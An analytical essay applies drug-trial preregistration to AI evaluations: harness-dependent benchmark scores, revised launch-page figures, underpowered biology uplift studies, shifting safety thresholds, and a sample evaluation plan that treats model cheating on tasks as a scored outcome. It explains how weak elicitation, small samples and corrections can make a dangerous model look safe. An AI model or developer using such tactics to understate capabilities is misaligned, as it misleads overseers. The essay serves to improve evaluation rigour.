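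OpenAI challenged the official ARC-AGI-3 setup after its own model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) recounts that the score puzzled the company's staff, who looked for an explanation. They found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest part of the record once it grew too long. When they kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with summaries, a feature called compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

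OpenAI has a good argument, because ChatGPT uses both settings and neither was designed for these games. But it examined the harness only because the score was low, and it says low scores had led it to a similar discovery on another test. Companies have much less reason to look for mistakes when a score is high. Different data would therefore have led to a different analysis, which is the problem Gelman and Loken describe.

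When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it on ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes that the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's developer designed. The table gives the scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

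| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The widely quoted scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best in each column. Picking the best makes little difference with the Provider Adapter, where every setting scores above 96%, but a large one with the Standard harness. Under the foundation's policy, each score comes from a single run, so nobody can tell whether the model plays better with no reasoning than with a little, or whether the 17.5% was bad luck.

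The same policy, published by ARC Prize, caps the cost of a run at $10,000. All 12 Astra runs cost more, from about $17,000 to $50,000. The announcement lists these costs but doesn't mention the cap. Exceeding it probably helped readers, who would otherwise have had no scores, but a plan isn't binding if the people who wrote it can ignore a rule without saying so.

Publishing both scores did not stop people from mixing them up. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

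ARC Prize says the harnesses measure two things: how models compare through the same minimal interface, and how well a model does with its maker's own tools. Regulators would call these two estimands. An analysis plan can designate one as primary, though it can't determine which one people ought to care about. The foundation's rule against harnesses had nearly designated a primary estimand, but some weeks after OpenAI's complaint the foundation added a second kind of official score. It announced the change and kept the original measure, so the new score is a disclosed alternative, but it was added after it was clear from the results whom it would help.

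### Scores that moved after the launch

OpenAI was less open about the scores on its launch page for Astra. Forlini compared copies of the page that the Internet Archive had saved over several hours, much as an auditor compares versions of a registry entry. The page first listed Astra's rate of hallucination, or making things up, as 4.2%, then as 2%, and later as 4.2% again. GPT-5.6 Sol's listed score on a cybersecurity test rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, which OpenAI said came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy.

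On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Astra stayed at 97.6% while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. These percentages all match counts out of 41. If there were 41 problems, Fable solved 36, then 32, then 34, while Astra solved 40 each time. A gap of a few problems can therefore look like a large difference in ability.

OpenAI said that most scores vary by a few points depending on the version, harness and run, and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates. Some changes favoured competitors, including higher scores for two of Anthropic's models on a health test. Chen was not surprised by late revisions, but Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy thought this might be a case of companies rerunning tests under different conditions to get better numbers.

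At least one change looks like selection under a stated rule. The draft that OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, its score at maximum effort. The published page gave a higher score from a lower effort setting, and a note there defines scores as "the maximum at any effort". Readers can't tell whether the other changes were corrections or selection, because OpenAI did not explain each edit on the page. A plan that listed the settings for every test would have let readers check, while still allowing honest corrections. Chen suggests that companies state what changed whenever they revise a score.

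### Repairing a faulty test

Sometimes a test needs correcting after models have been scored on it. In June 2026 Epoch AI, the research group behind FrontierMath, released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems, according to its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI had already scored many models on the old problems. No analysis plan could have prevented the errors, and keeping a wrong answer key for consistency would have made no sense.

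The way testers look for errors can still favour one result. SWE-bench Verified, a set of software faults, was a standard test of coding until OpenAI audited it in February 2026. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI checked 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. Starting with those problems was sensible, but an audit of failures can't find tests that accept wrong solutions.

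Suppose a model solves 30 of 50 problems, or 60%. If the testers examine only the 20 failures and remove seven faulty problems, the score rises to 30 of 43, or 70%. Removing seven faulty problems from the successes instead would have lowered it to 23 of 43, or 53%. Testers can avoid this bias by checking every problem, or a random sample, without knowing which ones the models solved. E9's blind review does the same for a trial. Testers should also rescore the older models, or a new model may seem better when only the test has changed.

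OpenAI's audit also found that leading models had seen some of the SWE-bench problems during training. Branford and Kraft describe a subtler version, in which developers train on examples that closely resemble the test. They also criticise OpenAI's relationship with FrontierMath, a test whose creation the company had paid for. OpenAI and the test's developer did not disclose this until OpenAI announced its o3 model, and only a verbal agreement kept OpenAI from training on the problems. Fixing the analysis in advance prevents none of this, because a model that has already seen the questions will do well under even the most rigorous plan.

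### What three model reports left out

All these tests measure abilities that companies like to advertise. Companies also test whether their models could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, and on those tests a low score is the convenient result. A tester who stops looking for better prompts too early can make a model appear safer than it is.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) examined how much companies disclose about such tests. They used a reporting checklist called STREAM to compare the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they compared, eight were fully met by at least one report for at least one test, and another eight were partly met. No report met the remaining seven.

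Individual tests scored lower than these totals suggest. The o3 report fully or partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another, while the Gemini report never met more than 5 of 19. None of the reports gave an example question or a full description of the elicitation. Without that description, a reader can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or poor elicitation.

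The o3 report includes a testing choice that a plan wouldn't have fixed. OpenAI used a test of practical virology in which the model picks one correct answer from several, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model has to find every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that the easier version did not show. OpenAI had stated which format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards, so this wasn't undisclosed selection. If OpenAI had registered the easier format beforehand, it would have followed its plan and missed the same improvement.

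The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison isn't exact, because the experts took a harder version of the virology test.

The audit covers only three reports, all from companies that disclosed more than most. It applies a standard that Reed and colleagues helped to write and that was published after the reports came out. They reduced the risk of unfair judgements by having two people assess most tests independently and by sending the results to the companies for comment. An unmet criterion shows only that a detail is missing, not that anyone misused the resulting freedom.

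One of the seven unmet criteria comes close to requiring an analysis plan. Under it, companies should state what results would have changed their conclusion about a model's danger, and whether they registered this in advance. OpenAI sets indicative thresholds internally, and Anthropic publishes a threshold for each test, but neither report explained how a different combination of scores would have led to a different conclusion. Reed and colleagues accept that companies may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole. They recommend that companies publish, before testing, an indicative list of results that would signal higher risk, and say companies could revise it as they learn more.

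## 2024 to 2026: tests meant to show that an AI model is not dangerous

A drug company hopes its trial will find a significant difference. A company that tests whether its AI model could help someone make a biological weapon hopes to find none, because a clear effect would put pressure on it to add safeguards or delay the release. A 5% significance level does not control the risk of missing a real effect, which depends largely on how many people the company recruits for the test.

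| | Drug trial | Test for dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|
| Result the company hopes for | A significant difference | No significant difference |
| Cost of a false positive | Patients take a useless drug | The company adds safeguards it didn't need |
| Cost of a false negative | Patients lose a useful drug | A dangerous model goes out with too few safeguards |
| A small or noisy study | Hurts the company | Helps the company |
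| A correction for multiple tests | Hurts the company | Helps the company |

A company that wanted a reassuring result could recruit few people, give them little practice with the model, or measure many outcomes and apply a statistical correction for testing them all. Each choice makes a real effect harder to detect, though the company could defend it on grounds of cost or caution. For the same reason, the European drug regulator discouraged such corrections in analyses of side effects.

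### OpenAI's biology study

An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports one with 100 participants, the largest of its kind at the time. Half were biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly split each cohort into 25 people with only the internet and 25 with the internet and GPT-4. The experts given GPT-4 used a special version that didn't refuse dangerous questions. The students given GPT-4 used the ordinary version, and some spent a lot of time trying to get around its refusals.

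Each participant answered five written research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. OpenAI measured five outcomes: accuracy, completeness, innovation, time taken and how hard the participants found the task. Graders scored the first three from 1 to 10 without knowing which answers came from people with GPT-4.

Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy and 0.82 points higher on completeness than experts without it. For students, the gains were 0.25 and 0.41. OpenAI tested every outcome for every task in both cohorts, applied a Bonferroni correction, and found no significant differences. It did not publish its significance threshold, but five outcomes, five tasks and two cohorts make 50 comparisons, so the threshold would have been 0.001 if OpenAI divided the 5% among all of them. OpenAI noted in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been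 significant if it had assessed only total accuracy and made no correction.

### Was the correction a mistake?

The psychologist Gary Marcus argued that OpenAI didn't need a Bonferroni correction because it had one obvious question from the start, whether GPT-4 made people more accurate. He wrote that the correction is for researchers who try many comparisons with no clear hypothesis and report whichever one works. He called the result the opposite of p-hacking, because in his view the needless correction had hidden a real effect. He also pointed out that a non-significant result can't prove there is no effect, especially with 25 people in a group.

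Marcus is right that the correction guarded against the less harmful error. His argument that accuracy was the obvious outcome is weaker, because he made it after seeing that accuracy had improved. In its publication, OpenAI mentions no registered plan and doesn't rank any of the five outcomes first. If GPT-4 had instead halved the time people needed, a critic could have called speed the obvious outcome.

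Two of his other arguments are weak. He noted that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which would happen one time in 32 if each task were a coin flip. But the same people did all five tasks, so a group that happened to contain slightly better biologists would probably lead on most of them. He also noted that 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a high score on one task, compared with 1 of 25 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference, its users would still get at least four of those five high scores about 17% of the time.

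OpenAI's own text answers much of this criticism. OpenAI wrote that most modern statistical methods aim to prevent false positives and p-hacking, whereas false negatives may do far more harm when the question is whether a model is dangerous. It also wrote that GPT-4 may have improved experts' access to information, and it disclosed the uncorrected result. These points are fair, but OpenAI also wrote in its summary that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift". That claim sets an upper limit on the effect, and OpenAI admits elsewhere that its sample was big enough to detect only very large effects.

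Walsh (2024), reviewing the study for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought the conclusion might also be overstated because OpenAI tested whether people could find information, not whether they could make anything. He noted that participants who missed an early step got no credit for correct later ones, so someone who knew almost everything could score about the same as someone who knew nothing.

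Marcus wanted a follow-up with more experts and a single preregistered test. Later studies have mostly addressed other questions. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* gave beginners up to 13 hours on written and computer-based problems and found substantial uplift. According to Thinking A.I.des' *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary, the share of correct answers rose from about 5% without AI models to 17% with them. These gains suggest that OpenAI's non-significant result was a poor guide to how much later models could help people with written tasks.

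### What 25 people per group can detect

Suppose GPT-4 raised scores by half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect. With 25 people in each group, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is √(2/25), or about 0.28 standard deviations. The expected z-score is therefore 0.5/0.28, or about 1.77, which is below the 1.96 needed for significance in a two-sided test at the 5% level. The study will reach significance only if chance adds at least 0.19 to the z-score, which happens about 42% of the time.

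| Significance level | Power, two-sided test | Power, one-sided test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 42% | 55% |
| 0.01 (corrected for 5 tests) | 21% | 29% |
| 0.001 (corrected for 50 tests) | 6% | 9% |

OpenAI used one-sided tests, so the right-hand column is closer to its case. Such a study would miss a medium-sized effect nearly half the time without a correction, and more than nine times in ten with a correction for 50 tests. Averaging each person's scores over the five tasks would reduce measurement noise and might help, but the correction would still remove most of the power.

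### Ruling out more than a tolerable uplift

Even without the correction, a company could still get a reassuring result by running a small study. Drug companies face a similar problem when they want to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one. In a non-inferiority trial, the company decides beforehand how much worse the new drug could be without mattering, a limit called the margin. The trial succeeds only if the confidence interval rules out the new drug being worse by more than the margin. An AI company could likewise set the largest tolerable uplift before the study and call the result reassuring only if the upper confidence limit is below it.

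Suppose the company decides that half a standard deviation is too much. The table shows how often it could announce a reassuring result under each rule, using a two-sided test or a 95% confidence interval.

| Rule for a reassuring result | People per group | If the model gives no uplift | If the uplift is half a standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No significant difference at 0.05 | 25 | 95% | 58% |
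| No significant difference at 0.01 | 25 | 99% | 79% |
| No significant difference at 0.05 | 63 | 95% | 20% |
| Upper limit below the margin | 25 | 42% | 2.5% |
| Upper limit below the margin | 63 | 80% | 2.5% |

Under the first rule, a company gains nothing by recruiting more people, because a larger study only makes it more likely to detect a problem. The margin rule gives a company with a harmless model a good reason to run a larger study, because with 25 people per group the model would pass only if the people using it did slightly worse than the others.

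The margin rule also removes the argument over the Bonferroni correction. If the company has to show a tolerable uplift on every outcome, the outcomes work like co-primary endpoints and need no correction for multiple testing.

The rule has two weaknesses. First, somebody has to choose the margin, and OpenAI wrote that nobody yet knew how much extra access to information would be dangerous. Second, anything that makes the two groups more alike makes the model look safer. Some participants in OpenAI's study, for example, had GPT-4 but never used it. Recruiting more people doesn't fix this problem, which E9 also warns about when patients in a non-inferiority trial stop their treatment.

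Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, propose that regulators require developers to publish and defend the assumptions behind any claim that a model lacks dangerous abilities. Developers may assume, for example, that the testers drew out the model's best performance, that they considered every relevant route to harm, and that a model that fails the test tasks would also fail the real ones. Barnett and Thiergart think developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions. A margin is useful only if such assumptions hold, because a narrow confidence interval around the wrong quantity doesn't show that a model lacks dangerous abilities.

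### Anthropic's limit of 2.8

Anthropic has come close to using a margin. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, an outside firm, graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial for the six other developers it compared, so it evidently did not count OpenAI's older study.

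*Claude 4*, a summary of Anthropic's published results, puts the limit for acceptable uplift at 2.8 times the control group's score. People using Claude Opus 4 scored 63% and the control group 25%, each give or take 13 points, for an uplift of 2.53 times. Anthropic judged this too close to the limit and released the model with stricter protections, explaining that it could "no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training.

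This puts the burden of proof in the right place, although Anthropic compared the limit with its best estimate instead of the upper end of the interval. The summary doesn't explain what the 13 points measure. If they are the standard deviation of individual scores, the most favourable reading, the upper end of the interval for the uplift would be about 3.6. If they are standard errors, it would be about 7.5. Either way, the trial could not have shown that the uplift was below 2.8, and Anthropic reached the cautious decision by judgement.

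### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of whether AI models help people do laboratory work, and not just write plans. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work without instruction on five tasks that resemble steps in building a virus, using materials that the team had chosen to be safe. The team randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use it with the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

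Hong and colleagues registered the trial's design before the participants started, and registered a separate statistical analysis plan after the start but before unblinding. The primary outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6%; p = 0.759).

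Before unblinding, the team replaced its planned statistical test with one that works better when successes are rare. It also cut the amount of virus needed for success to a fifth of the original figure, to match what its own staff could produce with the materials supplied. E9 allows such changes before unblinding, and the article discloses both.

The low success rates left the trial with little statistical power. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. They estimate that, at the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary from the non-profit that ran the trial, says that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

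The team therefore combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI models make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% credible interval, the range that contains the true value with 95% probability if the statistical model is right, runs from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues label this analysis post hoc, meaning they devised it after seeing the results.

| Figure | Planned before unblinding? | What the article uses it for |
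|---|---|---|
| 5.2% against 6.6% on the core tasks; ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | Yes, as the primary outcome | The conclusion that AI models did not significantly raise completion |
| 69% against 55% on growing cells (p = 0.059) | Yes, as a secondary outcome | A sign of benefit on one task |
| 80% against 63% on growing cells, among people who attended nearly every session (p = 0.025) | Yes, as a supporting analysis | Further evidence of benefit on that task |
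| 1.42 times per typical task (0.74 to 2.62) | No | An estimate of average uplift, and an upper bound on it |

Both intervals end at 2.62 only by coincidence. The article relies on the post-hoc interval more than its label suggests, saying that it excludes effects above 2.6 times and so gives policy discussions a firmer basis. This is the reasoning of a non-inferiority trial, but Hong and colleagues designed theirs to detect an advantage and set no margin. Someone could therefore now pick a limit of 3 and say the trial showed the models to be safe enough, or pick 2 and say it did not.

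The trial is still the best evidence on the question, and it makes a very large effect less likely. Hong and colleagues kept the disappointing primary outcome at the top of their article, although they had a significant result on growing cells. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by AI companies, paid for part of the work, and a null result suits its members. The Forum advised on the design but did not control it, and the blind assessment and registered plan left it little room to influence the result.

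METR (2026) published one co-author's lessons from the trial, which cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running, so the models it tested were out of date by the time the team published. The co-author recommends running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies use on each new model. Companies used to be able to rule out danger when their models scored worse than experts on biology questions, but models now beat the experts on most of those tests. He also advises companies to think in advance about which trial results would make them turn on safeguards.

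### Thresholds that change between releases

Developers' safety frameworks are meant to settle that decision in advance. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back a model. Anthropic describes its first policy, from September 2023, as if-then commitments, under which crossing a given level would trigger stricter protections. The threshold serves as a primary outcome and a significance level, because it sets before the test which result will count.

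*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the thresholds in the company's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy. A model would cross the weapons threshold if it could "significantly assist" people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use weapons, compared with what they could do with the online resources of 2023, funding and up to a year. The threshold specifies the comparison group and the time allowed, but not how much help is significant.

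Anthropic has since revised the policy repeatedly. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February, and the policy had reached version 3.4 by 8 July. The clearest documented change to a threshold came in version 3.3, which reworded CB-2, the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, the earlier wording described a model that helps "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and the new wording requires a model that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of such a weapon.

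Anthropic calls this change a clarification and disclosed it in its own report on Claude Opus 4.8. But a model could cross the old threshold and not the new one if it made a competent team much more dangerous without being able to replace the world's best specialists. Anthropic had already tested several capable models by then, and outsiders cannot tell how far the results shaped the new wording. Anthropic could settle the matter by judging the next few models against both versions.

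*RSP Evaluations*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, says that version 3.0 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) put less weight on tests that rule a threshold in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. Mythos Preview scored at or near the top of many of the tests, so those tests could no longer show that it was safe. Anthropic judged that the model had probably crossed the threshold for known weapons, but that catastrophic risk remained low. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, notes that the company still commits to at least its existing protections at the chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do.

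The threshold for AI research has changed in a similar way. In 2024 a model could cross it by fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, "as assessed by performance on representative tasks". Version 3.0 referred instead to AI doubling the rate of progress, and version 3.1 defined that more clearly without, according to the company, significantly changing the substance. In July 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 had not crossed the threshold and was "not close to substituting for" its research scientists and engineers. That may well be true, but an outsider could have checked a score on a fixed set of tasks more easily than a judgement about whether a model can replace the company's staff.

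## 2026: preregistration applied to AI evaluations

AI testers can borrow the drug companies' routine of writing a plan, dating it and explaining every departure from it. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, turns that routine into a six-phase protocol: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. Its structure comes from CRISP-DM, a standard data-mining procedure from the late 1990s. Testers file their plan in a time-stamped repository at the end of the third phase, then file the final report beside it at the end of the sixth and explain what they changed.

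Carro and colleagues allow testers to change the plan as long as readers can see the change. In the fifth phase, testers look through the data for unexpected patterns and adjust the analysis plan before carrying it out. E9, the drug regulators' guideline, allows this only while the analysts are blind, whereas AI testers can see which model produced which score. Protection against outcome switching therefore depends on testers honestly disclosing their changes at the end, and most of the preregistered psychology studies that Claesen and colleagues checked had changes that the authors didn't fully disclose.

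The plan can also stay private, so that only selected outsiders can read it. That makes sense for weapons-related tests, but a private plan is no more useful to the public than an SAP kept in a company's files.

Carro and colleagues work through six examples, five reconstructed from other people's finished studies and one hypothetical, so the examples can't show whether the protocol changes what testers report. They say the protocol suits neither very short timelines nor purely exploratory work, may not cover everything a large company does to test a frontier model, and applies less directly to uplift studies. They consider it most valuable for audits and high-stakes decisions, but tests before the launch of a frontier model are often hurried as well as high-stakes, which makes the protocol hard to use there.

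### When a run costs a dollar

Anyone can run a released model as often as they like before registering anything. Suppose a researcher wants to show that a model can spot lies in job applications. One evening she tries 20 prompts and finds one that gives a significant result. The next morning she preregisters that prompt and runs it again, so her plan predates the official run.

A drug company could hardly do the same, because a secret trial would take years. Even if it ran one, a second trial would have new patients, so a false positive would usually disappear. The researcher's model, however, will give much the same answers to the same applications, so her lucky result will recur.

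In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) argues that experiments on AI models need preregistration because they are so cheap. She quotes some economists who run such experiments and conclude the opposite, that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs "$1 and 30 seconds". Expense used to stop researchers from trying hundreds of versions, and she thinks a plan now has to do that instead. She compares this to systematic reviews, which researchers now register although anyone can reanalyse published studies for almost nothing. She is right about the danger, but a researcher can also run such a cheap experiment first and write the plan afterwards.

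To show how much freedom researchers have in designing and analysing an experiment, Vaccaro tested AI models for anchoring, the tendency to give higher estimates after seeing a high number. She combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and the answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430 versions of the experiment. For each, she calculated an index that is zero if the anchor has no effect and positive if estimates move towards the anchor. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' results ranged from strongly negative, meaning the anchor pushed estimates away, to above 1.

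A researcher could therefore report that AI models anchor as people do, that they don't anchor at all, or that they do the reverse. She could even choose three models that agree and present them as a check on each other.

Some of this spread, though, may reflect real differences between models, or in how one model behaves on different questions, rather than choices of analysis. Engzell made the same criticism of the immigration study. Only the outlier rule concerns what to do with data already collected. Vaccaro calls the exercise illustrative, and it does show that a result from one model and one prompt is weak evidence about "AI models" in general.

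Her template asks researchers to register:

- the exact version of the model, its settings, and limits on time, length and retries
- every prompt, word for word
- how they will treat refusals and unusable answers, and which model and prompt will do any automatic grading
- the primary outcome, the test and the rule for interpreting it
- how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, and whether the results shaped the hypothesis

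The last item addresses the researcher who tries 20 prompts and reports only the one that worked. It makes lying riskier, especially if she must also share raw outputs and code, but it still relies on her to report the 19 failures.

One registered version is also only one of many reasonable ones, and the many-analysts studies showed how much honest choices can differ. Vaccaro suggests registering all the models and prompts in advance, along with the rule for combining them, and then reporting every result.

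### Testing a model that doesn't exist yet

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a protocol for researchers who use AI models to label data. It relies on timing instead of disclosure. The researcher settles her procedure using current models, preregisters it, and then runs the analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards. She can't have tried her prompts on that model before preregistering, because it wasn't yet available.

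The plan has to define eligible models precisely enough that a stranger could identify them. It should name the model families, set limits such as a maximum price or a minimum benchmark score, and specify what share of unusable answers rules a model out. Otherwise the researcher could keep skipping models until she got the result she wanted.

Thomas and colleagues tried the idea on two tasks in which they knew there was nothing to find. In the first, models judged whether a person or an AI had written each of 100 peer reviews. The reviews came from a 2020 conference, before AI chatbots were widely available, so AI wrote none of them. In the second, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and said which day had fewer calories. The second day was lower in 49% of the pairs, but a dishonest researcher might want it to look lower more often, as if a diet programme had worked.

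Thomas and colleagues asked each question in 11 configurations on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. One configuration was a plain prompt, while others hinted at the desired answer, gave worked examples, raised the temperature (a setting for randomness in a model's answers) or sent ten items at once. They counted a configuration as a successful manipulation if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day in at least 53% of the pairs. They then checked whether the same configuration also succeeded on the next model to come out.

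| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0% | About 50% |
| Counts as manipulation | 3% or more | 53% or more |
| Usable results | 197 | 184 |
| Successful manipulations | 23 (12%) | 44 (24%) |
| Failed on the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| Succeeded again | 6 (26%) | 12 (27%) |

They also followed their own protocol. They registered their plan on 25 March 2026, after fourteen of the models had come out and before six others did. The first of those six was xAI's Grok 4.20, released on 31 March. Seven configurations had succeeded on GPT 5.4, the last model released before the plan, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20. This is a small test, because all seven results come from one pair of models and the same items.

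Thomas and colleagues also considered a researcher who cheats more cleverly, and found the protection weaker but still present. If the researcher registered the configuration with the strongest effect on the current model, or the one that had worked on the most models so far, it still failed on the next model at least 60% of the time, or at least 50% when all the models came from one company. Waiting for a new model without registering anything would not have been enough, because on four of the six later models, at least one of the 11 configurations worked. The protocol didn't seem to hide real effects either. When the team resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower, the next model detected this about as often as the original model did on a fresh sample.

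The diary result is less impressive than it looks. A configuration that had worked on one model worked on the next 27% of the time, but 24% of all results passed the threshold, so most of the successes were probably luck. A model guessing at random on each pair would reach the threshold of 53 out of 100 about 31% of the time. Thomas and colleagues note that statistical significance would require 59%, and only two of the 184 results reached that. Testing on new diaries would probably have guarded against luck as effectively as testing on a new model.

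Some configurations did steer the models in the peer-review task, where a success was about twice as likely to recur as its base rate would suggest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 11 to 13 of the 100 reviews as AI-written when it received them ten at a time, and none when it received them one at a time. The two models released just before it had the same fault to a lesser degree, so waiting for the next model would not have helped.

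At the pace of releases between August 2025 and May 2026, a researcher who registered on a random day would have waited a median of about ten days for the next release. Both tasks were simple two-way choices with 100 items each, so the 73% may not hold for other kinds of work.

A company that needs to know whether its new model is dangerous can't test a later model instead, but it can write the analysis plan and build the test before the new model exists. Outside testers can do both before they get access.

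### What testers and officials do now

The British government's AI Security Institute already works this way. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before the institute took its present name in February 2025, describes how staff design, review and approve their experiments, and even a draft of the report, before they receive the model. They call this preregistration. It covers the tasks, the scoring, the comparison groups, the kind of headline they expect to write and guidelines for elicitation. Staff work out the final prompts once they have the model. They tune on one set of tasks and score on another.

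Outside testers cannot choose an outcome based on a model's score before they get access to the model, so the date of access works like the unblinding of a trial. The company that built the model has no equivalent date because it can test versions throughout training.

The institute gives speed and quality as its reasons, because testers often have little time before a launch. It says its research directors and outside advisers review the plan but doesn't mention publishing it, so readers can't compare the plan with the report. It also states a goal of defining in advance which results would put a model above a threshold.

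Official rules require less. Carro and colleagues report that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to run state-of-the-art evaluations of serious risks, but mention no duty to fix the plan first. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that the code calls for "appropriate" access for outside testers without defining it, and that these testers often get limited access and little time. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists capability thresholds and conditions for halting deployment among the features that companies' published policies share. A threshold determines what happens after a given result, but testers still have to decide how to measure the capability.

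Voluntary guidelines are more specific. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting template, includes the question of whether a public, verifiable preregistration existed before the testers built the evaluation. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) has 33 guidelines for studies of people using AI. It recommends keeping the model version fixed throughout and sets a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims. In a test for dangerous uplift, that threshold would have the same drawback as OpenAI's correction. With 25 people per group and a medium-sized effect, it would cut the power of a two-sided test from 42% to about 15%.

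Few published evaluations give enough detail for anyone to check them against a plan. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), a preregistered audit of AI model studies published between 2022 and 2026, found that only 18.4% of the full-text papers gave the date of testing. Of those about models that can "reason" before answering, 21.2% reported whether the researchers had turned this feature on.

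A few teams have preregistered tests of frontier models. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) reports a physics test of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Before collecting data, the team locked its predictions, the exact prompts, the pass criteria and the grading scripts. Its software stops if a company's server returns a different model version from the one in the plan. The plan is stricter than those of most drug trials, but it doesn't rule out that someone tried the prompts first, because the team already had access to the models.

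### A one-page plan for one test

Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model could break into business networks. The plan below and its numbers are invented.

| Item | What the company writes before it starts |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to release the model without extra safeguards against hacking |
| Estimand | The share of break-ins, of a kind that takes a skilled professional a day, that this version can complete within five attempts, with its refusals switched off |
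| Primary outcome | The number of tasks solved out of 100; one success in five attempts counts as solved |
| Task set | 100 scoring tasks that the tuning team has never seen; 40 tuning tasks; 30 harder tasks in reserve; 10 easy tasks that an older model can solve |
| Harness and elicitation budget | Two people have ten working days to improve the prompts, tools and memory, using only the tuning tasks. If the best score rose in the last two days, they get five more. Then they freeze the setup. |
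| Cheating | Testers repair the task and run it again. If they can't repair it, it counts as solved. |
| Broken runs | Testers repeat a crashed run up to three times. A task with no valid result counts as solved. |
| Order of tests | Easy tasks, tuning, scoring tasks, then a week of open-ended probing by experts, whatever the scores |
| Threshold | The result is reassuring only if the model solves 13 tasks or fewer |
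| Deviation log | Every change, with its date, its reason and the scores that the testers had already seen |

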